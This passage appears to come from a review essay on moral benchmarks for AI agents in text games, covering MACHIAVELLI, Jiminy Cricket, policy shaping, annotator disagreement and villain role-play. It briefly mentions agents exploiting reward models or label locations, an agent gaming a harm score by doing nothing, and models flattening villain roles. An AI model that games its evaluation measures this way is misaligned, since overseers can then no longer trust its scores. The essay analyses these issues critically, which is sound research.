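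Each agent was steered away from one kind of act. With α = 1, the score for killing fell from 162 to 50 in one agent, and the score for deception fell from 142 to 65 in another. Averaged over all these agents, total violations were 95 and points 11.9, both close to the random agent's figures. With α = 0.5, violations were 100 and points 15.6. Even using the true labels, one kind of act at a time, the average for violations was 82. This is good evidence that the method can reduce a chosen kind of act, but much weaker evidence that it produces an agent that behaves well overall.

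The older method, the artificial conscience, achieved a better overall trade-off between points and violations. It produced 106 total violations, the same as policy shaping with α = 0.2, but earned 27.7 points instead of 19.2. However, policy shaping lets a developer change the target after training.

The classifiers also flag many harmless actions. The one for killing finds 94% of the labelled killings, but its published accuracy figures imply that only about 11% of the actions it flags carry that label. For the unfairness classifier, the share is about 1%. Mujtaba and colleagues accept false alarms in order to miss fewer violations, but the agent may have lost some points by avoiding harmless actions. The size of the benefit for physical harm is also uncertain, because the paper gives the score at α = 1 as 62 in the main results and 91 in the appendix.

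### When annotators disagree for moral reasons

Mujtaba and colleagues trained their classifiers only on scenes where the crowdworkers had reached a consensus. Discarding the other scenes removes careless labels, but it can also remove the cases in which people's values differ.

A majority label can hide the same differences. Imagine five annotators judge 50 scenes in which the player lies to a kidnapper to protect a hostage. Three think lying is always wrong, and two think this lie is right. The majority label is "wrong" in every scene, so an agent that always tells the truth gets a perfect score, even though it acts against the convictions of the same two annotators all 50 times.

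As with differences in taste, researchers can look for groups of annotators who consistently agree with each other, if they have kept each person's answers. Ammanabrolu and colleagues had five answers for each situation, which could support this analysis if the workers had each judged many of the same situations. They acknowledge that the games and labels lean heavily towards Western norms. If a group is missing from the annotators, its views will not appear in the data, even as disagreement.

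MACHIAVELLI avoids part of the problem because most of its questions are about what happened. People who disagree about whether a lie was justified can still agree that it was a lie. But adding up the answers still involves a moral judgement, because the total gives a lie to a kidnapper the same weight as a lie to a friend. Jiminy Cricket's *pro tanto* labels have the same limitation. They mark an act as bad in some respect, and the sum counts that in full even if the act was the best option available.

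### Wrongs that the labels miss

A low score is evidence of good behaviour only for the kinds of wrongdoing it counts. In their main tests, Mujtaba and colleagues counted the ten most common of MACHIAVELLI's thirteen kinds of violation, leaving out broken promises, vandalism and "other" wrongdoing. An agent could have broken every promise it made without changing its total, unless the same scene also involved one of the ten counted kinds.

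Failures to act are also hard to measure. MACHIAVELLI's violation questions mostly cover what the player does to others, so an agent that watches a companion bleed to death might commit no labelled violation. The separate well-being label might record the death, but only if the annotator blames the player for it. An agent can also get a harm score close to zero by standing still throughout the game, which most players would not want from a companion.

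Hendrycks and colleagues intended their labels only for evaluation. They wanted agents to learn from other sources of moral knowledge, because nobody could supply such detailed feedback in realistic settings. Training on the labels could also make the measure less reliable, because an agent could learn where the labels are, just as agents in earlier experiments learned to exploit a frozen reward model. The researchers used automated checks and test play to reduce labelling errors, but they acknowledge that human error and unexpected behaviour in the code still leave some scenes with labels that people would not expect.

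### Villains that players want

A player may want a character to do things that the labels count as harm. If the story is about a treacherous queen, an agent that plays her without deceiving anyone would score well but ruin the plot.

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models play such roles. The researchers took 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels, and had 18 model configurations continue a scene in character. Other language models marked every departure from the character's personality. The average scores for staying in character were 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. In one scene between two scheming rulers, a model replaced their subtle manipulation with insults and threats.

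Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, which teaches models to be honest and helpful. The errors only partly support this. Among the villains, characters described as cruel lost an average of 3.33 points and manipulative ones 3.39, but those described as loyal lost 3.74. Loyalty doesn't conflict with safety training, so something else must also make characters hard to play, perhaps the mixture of traits. No players took part, so the study doesn't show how much players mind a badly acted villain.

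The study shows that staying faithful to a role can conflict with keeping a low harm score. Policy shaping could serve either aim. When Mujtaba and colleagues reversed its direction, with α = 0.8, the deception score of the agent trained with a conscience rose from 98 to 162. A developer could use this to make a villain more deceitful, but the result would count as a failure on a harm benchmark.

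### A public standard or each player's taste

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate the objection that any fixed set of labels favours some moral views over others. They reply that their labels are a first look at how agents behave, not absolute judgements, and are enough to expose games that reward serious wrongdoing. They invite others to relabel the marked scenes under different moral frameworks, and strongly discourage using their framework in deployed systems.

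They worry that future agents will train on many games and carry habits such as murder and theft into other settings, which is why they did not simply ask players what they like. A player who enjoys a ruthless agent is a poor judge of that risk, since other people would bear the consequences. The same problem arises in multiplayer games, where one player's taste for cheating spoils the match for the others.

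A fixed standard also lets researchers compare agents from different years and lets critics inspect and dispute the list of wrongs. If each agent were scored against its own player's taste, a developer could call almost any behaviour aligned by finding someone who liked it. But researchers still have to justify the acts and weights they choose for a public standard, and it can't be used to judge whether a particular villain suits the story.

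Publishing a separate count for each kind of act, along with the weights, would let readers with different values calculate their own totals. Developers could then ask players whether the character's behaviour suits its role. They would also need to record whom the agent wrongs, because this matters more to a player than either benchmark's total shows. A player may want a villain who betrays the hero. But if the same agent lies to her about whether the game has saved her progress, it wrongs a real person, and she has reason to object even if she enjoys the villain.
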